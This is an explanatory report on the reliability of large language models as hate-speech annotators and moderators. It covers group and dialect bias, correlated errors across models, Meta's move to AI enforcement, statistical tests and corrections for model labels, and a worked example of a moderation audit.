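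One proposed explanation divides an annotator's bias into two parts, whom the annotator pictures when thinking of the group and how the annotator turns that picture into a number. The formula adds the two parts before squaring the total. Two errors of 0.05 in the same direction therefore produce a squared bias of 0.01, twice what they would contribute separately, while the same errors in opposite directions cancel out. A person's identity may push both parts the same way, whereas a model's two errors may come from different stages of training. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not measure the parts separately.

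Duan and colleagues found that people's estimates of a group's view vary less than labels collected directly from the group's members, but are more biased. At equal cost, direct labels usually gave better results. Estimates from outsiders became worthwhile when group members were expensive to recruit and the budget was small. On a limited budget, the best results came from combining many cheap estimates from outsiders with a few direct labels used to correct the outsiders' bias.

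### Narrow groups and small differences

Models predict some groups' judgments less accurately than others'. Amin and colleagues had models estimate what share of a group would consider a chatbot's reply unsafe, in the same 350 conversations that Movva and colleagues had used. For all 16 models, error rose as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women.

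Part of that rise may come from the benchmark, because a narrower group has fewer raters and its measured average is less reliable. If 11 raters represent a group that splits 70–30, their average has an expected squared error of about 0.02. However, several models' errors fell when the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men and then to those with no more than a high school education, so neither narrowness nor the shrinking number of raters alone determines the error.

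A model that accurately estimates how toxic a comment seems in general can also have a low error for a particular group, even if it predicts the same rating for every group. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether models could predict which comments two groups would rate differently, and by how much.

Men's and non-binary people's estimates of the differences between their groups had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences. The correlation was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting, although GPT-5.1 came close to the human result with less reasoning. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people (0.34 versus 0.27, not a statistically significant difference). This is better than GPT-4's near-zero result in the test by Movva and colleagues, but even a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the differences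 unpredicted.

### When reasoning makes estimates worse

Letting a model reason before it answers can make it less accurate at estimating how people would react to a comment. Amin and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found that the models often switched from estimating those reactions to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

One comment included the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, on the grounds that they were not the target, but the real figure was 89%.

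Reasoning lowered the estimates of the models in this analysis. This helped Qwen3 8B, because its average estimate without reasoning was 79%, well above the true average of 63%, but it hurt Qwen3 32B, because its average was already slightly too low at 61%. Judging a comment against a definition is also what a platform wants when it asks a model to apply a written rule, so this behavior could be useful there.

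### What a group's average leaves out

The results from Amin and colleagues concern a group's average view. For a yes-or-no question, that average is the percentage who say yes, which shows how evenly the group is split but not which members object or why. On a rating scale, the average can also hide the split, as it did for the Reddit comment that men and women rated equally offensive on average. A model that answers only "toxic" or "not toxic" doesn't provide even the percentage.

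A platform also can't decide what to do from an accurate average alone. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the platform still has to decide whether that is enough to remove it, and whether to give more weight to the reactions of the people it attacks. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, even when a model would estimate their views more accurately.

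Human annotation often discards disagreement too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labeled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. It finds that 42.6% of disagreements were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A majority vote discards the minority's view of where the line between the two falls. The paper also tests classifiers trained to preserve those views, using either the full split of votes or each annotator's labels separately, but these classifiers remained inaccurate on the borderline posts.

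A platform that keeps each annotator's vote can later check who was outvoted, but it can't do this with a single label from a model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so relying on them for contested tasks such as hate speech detection can hide valuable disagreement. Giving one model several personas may not solve the problem, since *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) found that Llama 2's personas agreed with each other more than human annotators did.

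### Can models predict where people disagree?

If a model could predict how people would split on each post, a platform could keep some information about their disagreement without collecting many labels. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of annotators would apply a label. The tasks included detecting hate speech in posts from Gab.

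In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label predicted human disagreement better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. A model's repeated answers are therefore a poor substitute for a pool of people, even though they can be counted like votes.

On a random sample of Gab posts, the best language model's predictions of annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual disagreement. DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human-labeled posts, reached 0.55.

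Language models had more trouble with posts that divided people almost evenly. Ni and colleagues selected 200 such posts, in which between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. The best model's predictions of the split were off by 17 percentage points on average. Guessing 50% every time would have done at least as well, because the true share was never more than about 17 points from half. But a platform would need to know which posts were contested before it could guess 50% for them.

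Models trained to reason through problems with a single correct answer, such as math problems, did worse on contested posts than comparable conventional models. They won only 18% of the matched comparisons across the study's tasks. In the disagreements the researchers read, the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the guideline the same way. This resembles what Amin and colleagues observed, a shift from estimating reactions to applying a definition. Asking conventional models to reason step by step improved their performance, so reasoning itself may not be the problem.

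Evidence from political science is more encouraging. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with three human coders on texts from 14 published studies. The models matched the third coder about 81% to 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and about 65% of the time when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided the coders. Most models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less.

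Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people find the same texts ambiguous, so they suggest using disagreement between models to choose texts for people to review. A platform that relies on one model could not do this. The three coders were the paper's authors, all doctoral students at Harvard, and the tasks included identifying texts about taxes or fiscal policy, so the results provide little evidence about posts on which social groups disagree because of their experiences or values.

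*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on four content moderation datasets. All four were less certain about posts on which annotators disagreed more. But when models gave a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger of the four were more confident than the smaller ones. Low confidence can therefore help identify contested posts, but a model's confidence in a label doesn't guarantee that anyone would agree with it. Most posts in three of the datasets had only about six annotators, so some of the labels that no annotator chose may be ones that a seventh person would have given.

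Models can better capture how annotators differ if they have examples of individual annotators' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which systems had to predict both the spread of labels on a post and each annotator's own label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), from one of the competing teams, reports that a language model given examples could predict individual annotators' labels, and that combining these predictions gave competitive estimates of the spread. This method predicts how a pool of annotators would label new posts, but someone has to recruit those annotators first.

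### The same mistake on every post

Replacing people with a model also changes who is affected by errors. Suppose 30% of human moderators would wrongly remove a friendly use of a reclaimed slur. If one randomly chosen moderator judges each post, someone who writes ten such posts will lose about three of them. If a majority vote of five moderators decides each post, the expected loss falls to between one and two. A single model could remove all ten or none, depending on whether it classifies this usage correctly.

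A single model's consistency has advantages. Users who write similar posts get the same treatment, an auditor can find a repeated mistake more easily than scattered ones, and correcting the model corrects every later label. But until someone notices the mistake, the same people keep losing their posts, and an appeal won't help if the same model decides it.

Moving to another platform may not help either, because a platform that uses the same model with the same instructions will usually make the same mistake. A different model might not, but nearly all the models Törnberg tested were biased against African American English, so someone who writes in that dialect could face similar treatment on many platforms, even if they use models from different companies.

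A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) suggests how large the effect could be. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. Shared rejections in moderation aren't all mistakes either, since every platform should reject a death threat.

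### Can several models replace a pool?

A platform could have several models vote, but this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The formula for error shows how much. Its two variance terms add up to $V/n_{\text{eff}}$, where:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\gamma}$$

The effective number of annotators is the number of independent annotators that would reduce variance as much as the $k$ correlated ones do. Studies of model panels usually calculate the correlation $\gamma$ from which items each model gets wrong, so a bias that the models share also raises $\gamma$.

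Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this measure to models that chose the better of two chatbot replies. Their main panel of ten judges consisted of five small models, each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to moderation, the three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker models raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71%,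 because the weaker models tended to make different mistakes.

Other tasks show similar patterns:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. They were worth about two independent votes, compared with an estimated four to six for ten people. Even when all nine agreed, they differed from the majority of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time.
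- Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time, although some wrong answers are more tempting than others.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters.

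None of these studies measured errors in moderation labels, and models from different developers can give the same hateful sentence very different scores. But models with different thresholds can still share a bias, as Sachdeva and Boudol's models appeared to on the hate speech question. A unanimous vote by several models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially where people disagree.

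### When there is no diverse pool

Defenders of model labeling can reply that the diverse pool of annotators in these comparisons often doesn't exist. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), for example, had models label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. To check the labels, they recruited 34 crowdworkers, who labeled about 1% of the posts. Twenty-four were men, 10 were women, and none were non-binary or under 25. The model labels may have problems, but the realistic alternative was more labels from a pool like this one.

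Researchers can struggle to find enough annotators from a particular group even when they set out to recruit them. Amin and colleagues collected an average of only 3.5 estimates per comment from non-binary people, and they note that each further requirement, such as where participants live, reduces the number of people available. A platform that would otherwise collect three labels per post from whoever was available, and keep only the majority label, may lose little information about disagreement by using a model instead.

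This reply is strongest for broad groups, whose average views models can estimate fairly well, and weaker for the groups that are hardest to recruit. Models may have seen little text by these groups, and without enough labels from their members, nobody can tell how biased a model's estimates of their views are. One compromise, based on the approach that worked best for Duan and colleagues, is to have a model supply many cheap estimates and use a few labels from members of the group to correct them.

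## What should be checked before a model labels or removes posts?

### Meta's shift to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement and that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply human moderators (*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta, 2026). The new tools are built on large language models, according to *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026). By June, these models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

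Meta says that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. But employees told the *Guardian* in November that the systems often get nuance wrong, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have only half their former staff, and users find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed.

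Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while errors increase in one language or dialect. Meta's statement gives no error rates for particular languages, groups or types of violation. The early results Meta published in March cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not hate speech. Success with scams is weak evidence of success with hate speech, since people rarely disagree about whether a fake login page is a scam.

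The standard used to judge the model should also be checked. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than existing methods. If those reviewers misread a dialect in the same way as the model, the model's error will count as a correct decision.

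A dispute in Brazil shows why someone might need separate figures. In October 2026, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, after President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his reach. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. According to Wallace, prosecutors replied that the errors had differed by candidate, and that Meta had not properly explained how its AI tool treated content about each one. A low overall error rate would not show whether the errors affected one candidate more than the other.

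The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, also opened an inquiry into language-model moderation on October 1. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists bias, invented output and trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language as known risks. The Board invites comments on how language models compare with human reviewers and older classifiers, how they perform in languages with little training text, and how to audit them. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so its findings may include evidence that outside researchers lack.

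### Training a classifier on a model's labels

A language model can also shape moderation indirectly, by labeling the posts that a smaller, cheaper classifier learns from. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They collected about 278,000 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six major political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 about immigration. The task was to identify hostility toward immigrants, not criticism of immigration policy.

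Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 of the comments. At least three workers labeled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority label served as the test standard. The other 3,800 got one label each, for training. GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974 comments about immigration, and Qwen3.5 labeled nearly all of them. People and models answered the same two questions: does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively? A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

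The researchers used the labels to train classifiers from four small pretrained models. The scores are macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights the rarer and more common categories equally.

| Training labels | Cost of labels | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
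| Nearly 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| Nearly 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | Run on own hardware | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of human labels. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels and gave better results on three of the four classifiers. The human labels gave the best result on the fourth, german-bert. Collecting three human labels per comment might have improved the human results, because a majority vote would have removed some individual mistakes, but it would have tripled the cost.

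Classifiers with similar scores can differ in their balance of false alarms and misses. Those trained on human labels raised about 2.1 false alarms for each anti-immigrant comment they missed. The ratio was almost the same for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, but it was 3.2 for those trained on Qwen3.5's.

Classifiers trained on either model's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They had a confidence above 90% in 11% to 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these errors.

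Some errors were concentrated in comments about border control, which GPT-5.2 labeled anti-immigrant 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 55 points more often. Hakimi and colleagues report that these errors had a negligible effect on overall scores. A platform that relied on such labels could therefore remove ordinary arguments for stricter borders while its overall scores still looked accurate.

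Splitting the task into two questions prevented other errors of this kind. GPT-5.2 labeled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant when it had to decide everything in a single question, and 34% when it was asked two, which was within a point of the human rate. The change probably helped human annotators too. Their agreement was 0.175 (Fleiss' kappa) in an early pilot with a single question, and 0.43 to 0.49 on a similar measure with two.

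The six crowdworkers all lived in Germany, and most were white. A higher score means that a classifier came closer to their majority view, which immigrants might not share. GPT-5.2 reviewed 500 of the comments that the initial filter had discarded and found none about immigration, but it and the filter model could have missed the same coded references.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes a finding

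Researchers who measure hate speech with a model's labels may get a different answer if they use another model or reword the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 social science labeling tasks, including three about hate speech, with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets containing "Trump" are more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels led to a different one.

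Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50% of the time. This measure gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference, and random conclusions would be wrong about 62% of the time. The models' labels hid real differences more often than they created false ones. Errors were most common near the threshold of statistical significance, where about 70% of conclusions were wrong.

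By choosing among the models and prompts tested, a researcher who wanted a particular result could find a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and could reverse 68.3% of the real differences. These figures describe a deliberate search through at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, not ordinary carelessness. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

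Careful prompting did little to reduce the risk, since the type of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. The risk may be higher for contested posts than these results suggest, because the researchers removed items on which human annotators disagreed. It may be lower for newer models, because more capable models generally carried less risk and the strongest ones tested were versions of GPT-4o and other models from 2025 or earlier.

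### Choosing the standard

An audit needs a standard to compare the model with. For prescriptive labels, which apply a written policy, the best standard comes from people who know the policy well, understand the language of the posts and can explain their decisions. For descriptive labels, which record how a community sees a post, the best standard is its members' reactions, including their disagreements.

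Suppose a policy bans attacks on religious believers but allows mockery of their beliefs. A post mocks a Muslim practice, and 70% of Muslims surveyed call it hateful. A model that labels the post "allowed" may be applying the policy correctly, even though the label poorly reflects how Muslims see the post. The survey can't show that the model misapplied the policy, but it could be a reason to change the policy.

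Annotators need to know which of these jobs they have. The TikTok workers had fixed questions but still had to decide for themselves what counts as a negative portrayal, and they disagreed more about that than about whether a comment concerned immigration. Some of the models' apparent errors could therefore be differences of opinion on a point the instructions left open.

### Comparing errors by target, dialect and annotator

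To check for bias by target, an auditor can calculate how often the model flags harmless posts about each group and how often it misses attacks on each group. The auditor has to keep the two rates separate, because a model that over-flags posts about Muslims and misses attacks on gay people could have the same accuracy for both groups. The auditor should also compare similar posts, since some groups attract worse abuse than others. The Rasch model can adjust for this when many raters have scored the posts.

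Dialect needs its own check because it concerns who is writing, not who the post is about. Matched pairs of messages, like Törnberg's, can test for this bias without human labels. If a policy treats both versions alike, any consistent difference in the model's labels is a fault. But the pairs don't show how many real users lose posts. To find that out, the auditor needs real posts and people who understand the dialect.

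Comparing a model's labels with those of each group of annotators can show which group's judgments the model reproduces. The comparison is fair only if enough members of each group label the same posts, and it can't show which group is right.

None of these checks can replace the others. A model could treat every target alike and still over-flag posts written in a particular dialect. Comparisons based on human labels can't reveal a bias that the model shares with the people who wrote those labels.

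### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. It usually needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items that several of them have labeled. For categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful", it works as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator, here called Ana.
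2. For each post, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model and what share agree with Ana.
3. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as Ana's ($\rho_{\text{model}}$) and how often Ana's is at least as high as the model's ($\rho_{\text{Ana}}$). Ties count for both.
4. Test whether $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is significantly greater than $\rho_{\text{Ana}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using a model.
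5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 posts the model agrees with the others better than Ana does on 15, Ana does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is 0.80 and $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$ is 0.85. The test statistic is:

$$t = \frac{(\rho_{\text{Ana}} - \rho_{\text{model}}) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

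Here $n$ is the number of posts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, about 0.59 in this example. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model wins at 0.2, where $t$ is about −2.5, but not at 0.1, where $t$ is about −0.8.

The model can therefore win even if it agrees with the other annotators less often than Ana does. A model that passes is close enough to people to justify the savings, but not necessarily better than they are. An auditor should choose the allowance before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one that produces the result they want.

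The researchers tried six models on ten datasets, none of them about hate speech. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Performance varied even within a dataset. In one, the models evaluated chatbots' replies to queer teenagers in ten respects. All the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed in four other respects, which often required more emotional or contextual understanding. A platform would need to test each rule separately, because a model that can identify threats may still misread reclaimed slurs.

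The test is a poor check of whether a model's labels reflect minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a variant for datasets without shared annotators, simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. If only one in five annotators belongs to the group a post attacks, a model could pass even if its labels don't reflect that group's views. The paper recommends other versions of the test for representing each perspective.

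Low agreement among people is also a problem for this variant, because its allowance grows as people disagree more. Random labels began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Opinions about borderline hate speech may not meet that condition. When Röttger and colleagues asked workers for their personal views, the workers' answers had a kappa of only 0.20.

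### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

If the goal is to estimate how common hate speech is, a small set of human labels can correct a much larger set from a model. The basic method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the human average as:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels $m$ on all $N$ posts. The second is the average difference between human labels $h$ and model labels on a random sample of $n$ posts. Suppose a model flags 12% of 100,000 posts. In a random sample of 500 of them, the model flags 13% and people flag 10%. The model's rate seems to be 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 9%.

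This formula assumes one human average to estimate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) adapts it to estimate a separate average for each group of annotators. The paper's method, Perspective-Driven Inference, uses a random set of human labels to estimate how the model's errors vary with annotators' age, gender and other attributes. It then collects more labels from the groups for which the model seems least accurate. Weighting prevents the extra labels from distorting the result.

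The test used ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, with a budget of 200 human labels. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates for GPT-5.2 were from the real group averages.

| Method | Average error across three age groups | Error for people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Model with examples in the prompt | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Model with a persona | 19.7 | 28.4 |
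| Correction from a random human sample | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the improvement came from having any human labels at all. Directing more of them to difficult groups slightly reduced the error for older people but increased the average error. The reduction for older people was larger on politeness ratings, where their error fell from 13.6 points with a random sample to 11.2. But the uncorrected model, with no examples or persona, did almost as well, at 11.5.

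Perspective-Driven Inference can also direct human labeling to the wrong groups. It looks for groups whose ratings differ from the model's, but the ratings may differ because the model misjudges the group or because the group's members disagree among themselves. Mehrotra and colleagues note that the method would require more work from groups that models represent poorly, which are often already marginalized, and that pay should reflect this.

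Corrections can make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false differences to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. A small human sample may therefore be enough for a researcher worried mainly about false findings.

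These methods correct averages rather than individual labels. A moderator can use them to find out that a model flags too many posts, but not to decide which ones to restore.

### Reviewers who see the model's label

If a platform has people review a model's labels, the reviewers may adopt the labels they are supposed to check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by having 410 crowdworkers assign themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to quotes from community conversations. Five people labeled each quote, and some groups saw labels suggested by a model.

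For conversations in New York, the majority vote of workers who saw no suggestions matched 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the share was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. Seeing suggestions didn't make workers faster, but most groups that saw them felt more confident.

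The drift also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. An audit that uses labels from reviewers who saw the model's suggestions could therefore approve the model mainly because the reviewers had copied it.

Some of the change may have been an improvement, since with 20 possible labels, a suggestion could have reminded workers of a theme they had overlooked. A yes-or-no question about hate speech leaves less to overlook, so suggestions could have a smaller effect in moderation, and experienced moderators might be less swayed by them than crowdworkers. Until someone tests this on moderators, it is safer for audit labels and appeal decisions to come from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

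### An invented audit

Suppose a platform wants to replace its reviewers with a model and tests both on 10,000 posts. One-tenth of the posts are in a minority dialect. A panel that includes speakers of the dialect applies the written policy to every post without seeing anyone else's labels, and finds that 5% of the posts in each dialect break the rules. These are the mistakes, judged by the panel's labels:

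| | Majority dialect (9,000 posts) | Minority dialect (1,000 posts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: harmless posts flagged | 342 (4%) | 38 (4%) | 380 |
| Model: harmless posts flagged | 156 (2%) | 190 (20%) | 346 |
| Reviewers: violations missed | 135 (30%) | 15 (30%) | 150 |
| Model: violations missed | 104 (23%) | 11 (22%) | 115 |

The model makes 461 mistakes, 13% fewer than the reviewers' 530, and finds 385 violations, 10% more than their 350. Its accuracy is 95.4%. These averages match those Meta reported, but speakers of the minority dialect would have five times as many harmless posts removed as before. Meta's real system may not have this problem, but its published averages aren't enough to rule it out.

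Comparing false-flag rates by dialect shows whether a model wrongly flags posts in a minority dialect more often. Comparing rates by the group a post targets might miss this, because the affected posts could be about anything. Matched pairs, which present the same harmless message in two dialects, would help explain the cause. If the model flags the minority-dialect version more often, the dialect itself is at least partly responsible. If it treats both versions alike, the real posts probably differ in some other way, such as how often they contain profanity.

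The alternative annotator test could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 100 posts would include about ten in the minority dialect, and the model would wrongly flag about two of them. The platform would have to run the test on a separate sample from that dialect, with annotators who understand it.

The panel's knowledge of the dialect also affects the audit's result. If a different panel had wrongly marked as violations 150 of the harmless minority-dialect posts that the model flagged, the audit would have counted those flags as correct. The model would then appear to have flagged only 5% of harmless posts (40 of 800) instead of 20% (190 of 950).

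Sample size limits what the platform can detect. An audit of 500 random posts would include about 48 harmless ones in the minority dialect. That is enough to notice a false-flag rate of 20%, but not to distinguish 4% from 8%, a difference of about two posts. The platform would need to collect extra posts from smaller groups.

A researcher who used the model's labels to compare the dialects would also wrongly conclude that speakers of the minority dialect break the rules about four times as often as other speakers, because the model flags 22.9% of posts in the minority dialect and 5.6% of the others. Human labels from a random sample of each dialect would correct both estimates to about 5%, but the 190 harmless posts would remain flagged.

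To protect those posts, the platform could stop automatic removals in the minority dialect and have people who understand it decide each case without seeing the model's label. It would need to identify the dialect reliably and keep checking posts the model passes, since reviewing only flagged posts can't reveal missed violations. If the platform changes the model or the prompt, it should repeat the audit on new posts, because a change that fixes errors in this dialect could create errors elsewhere.
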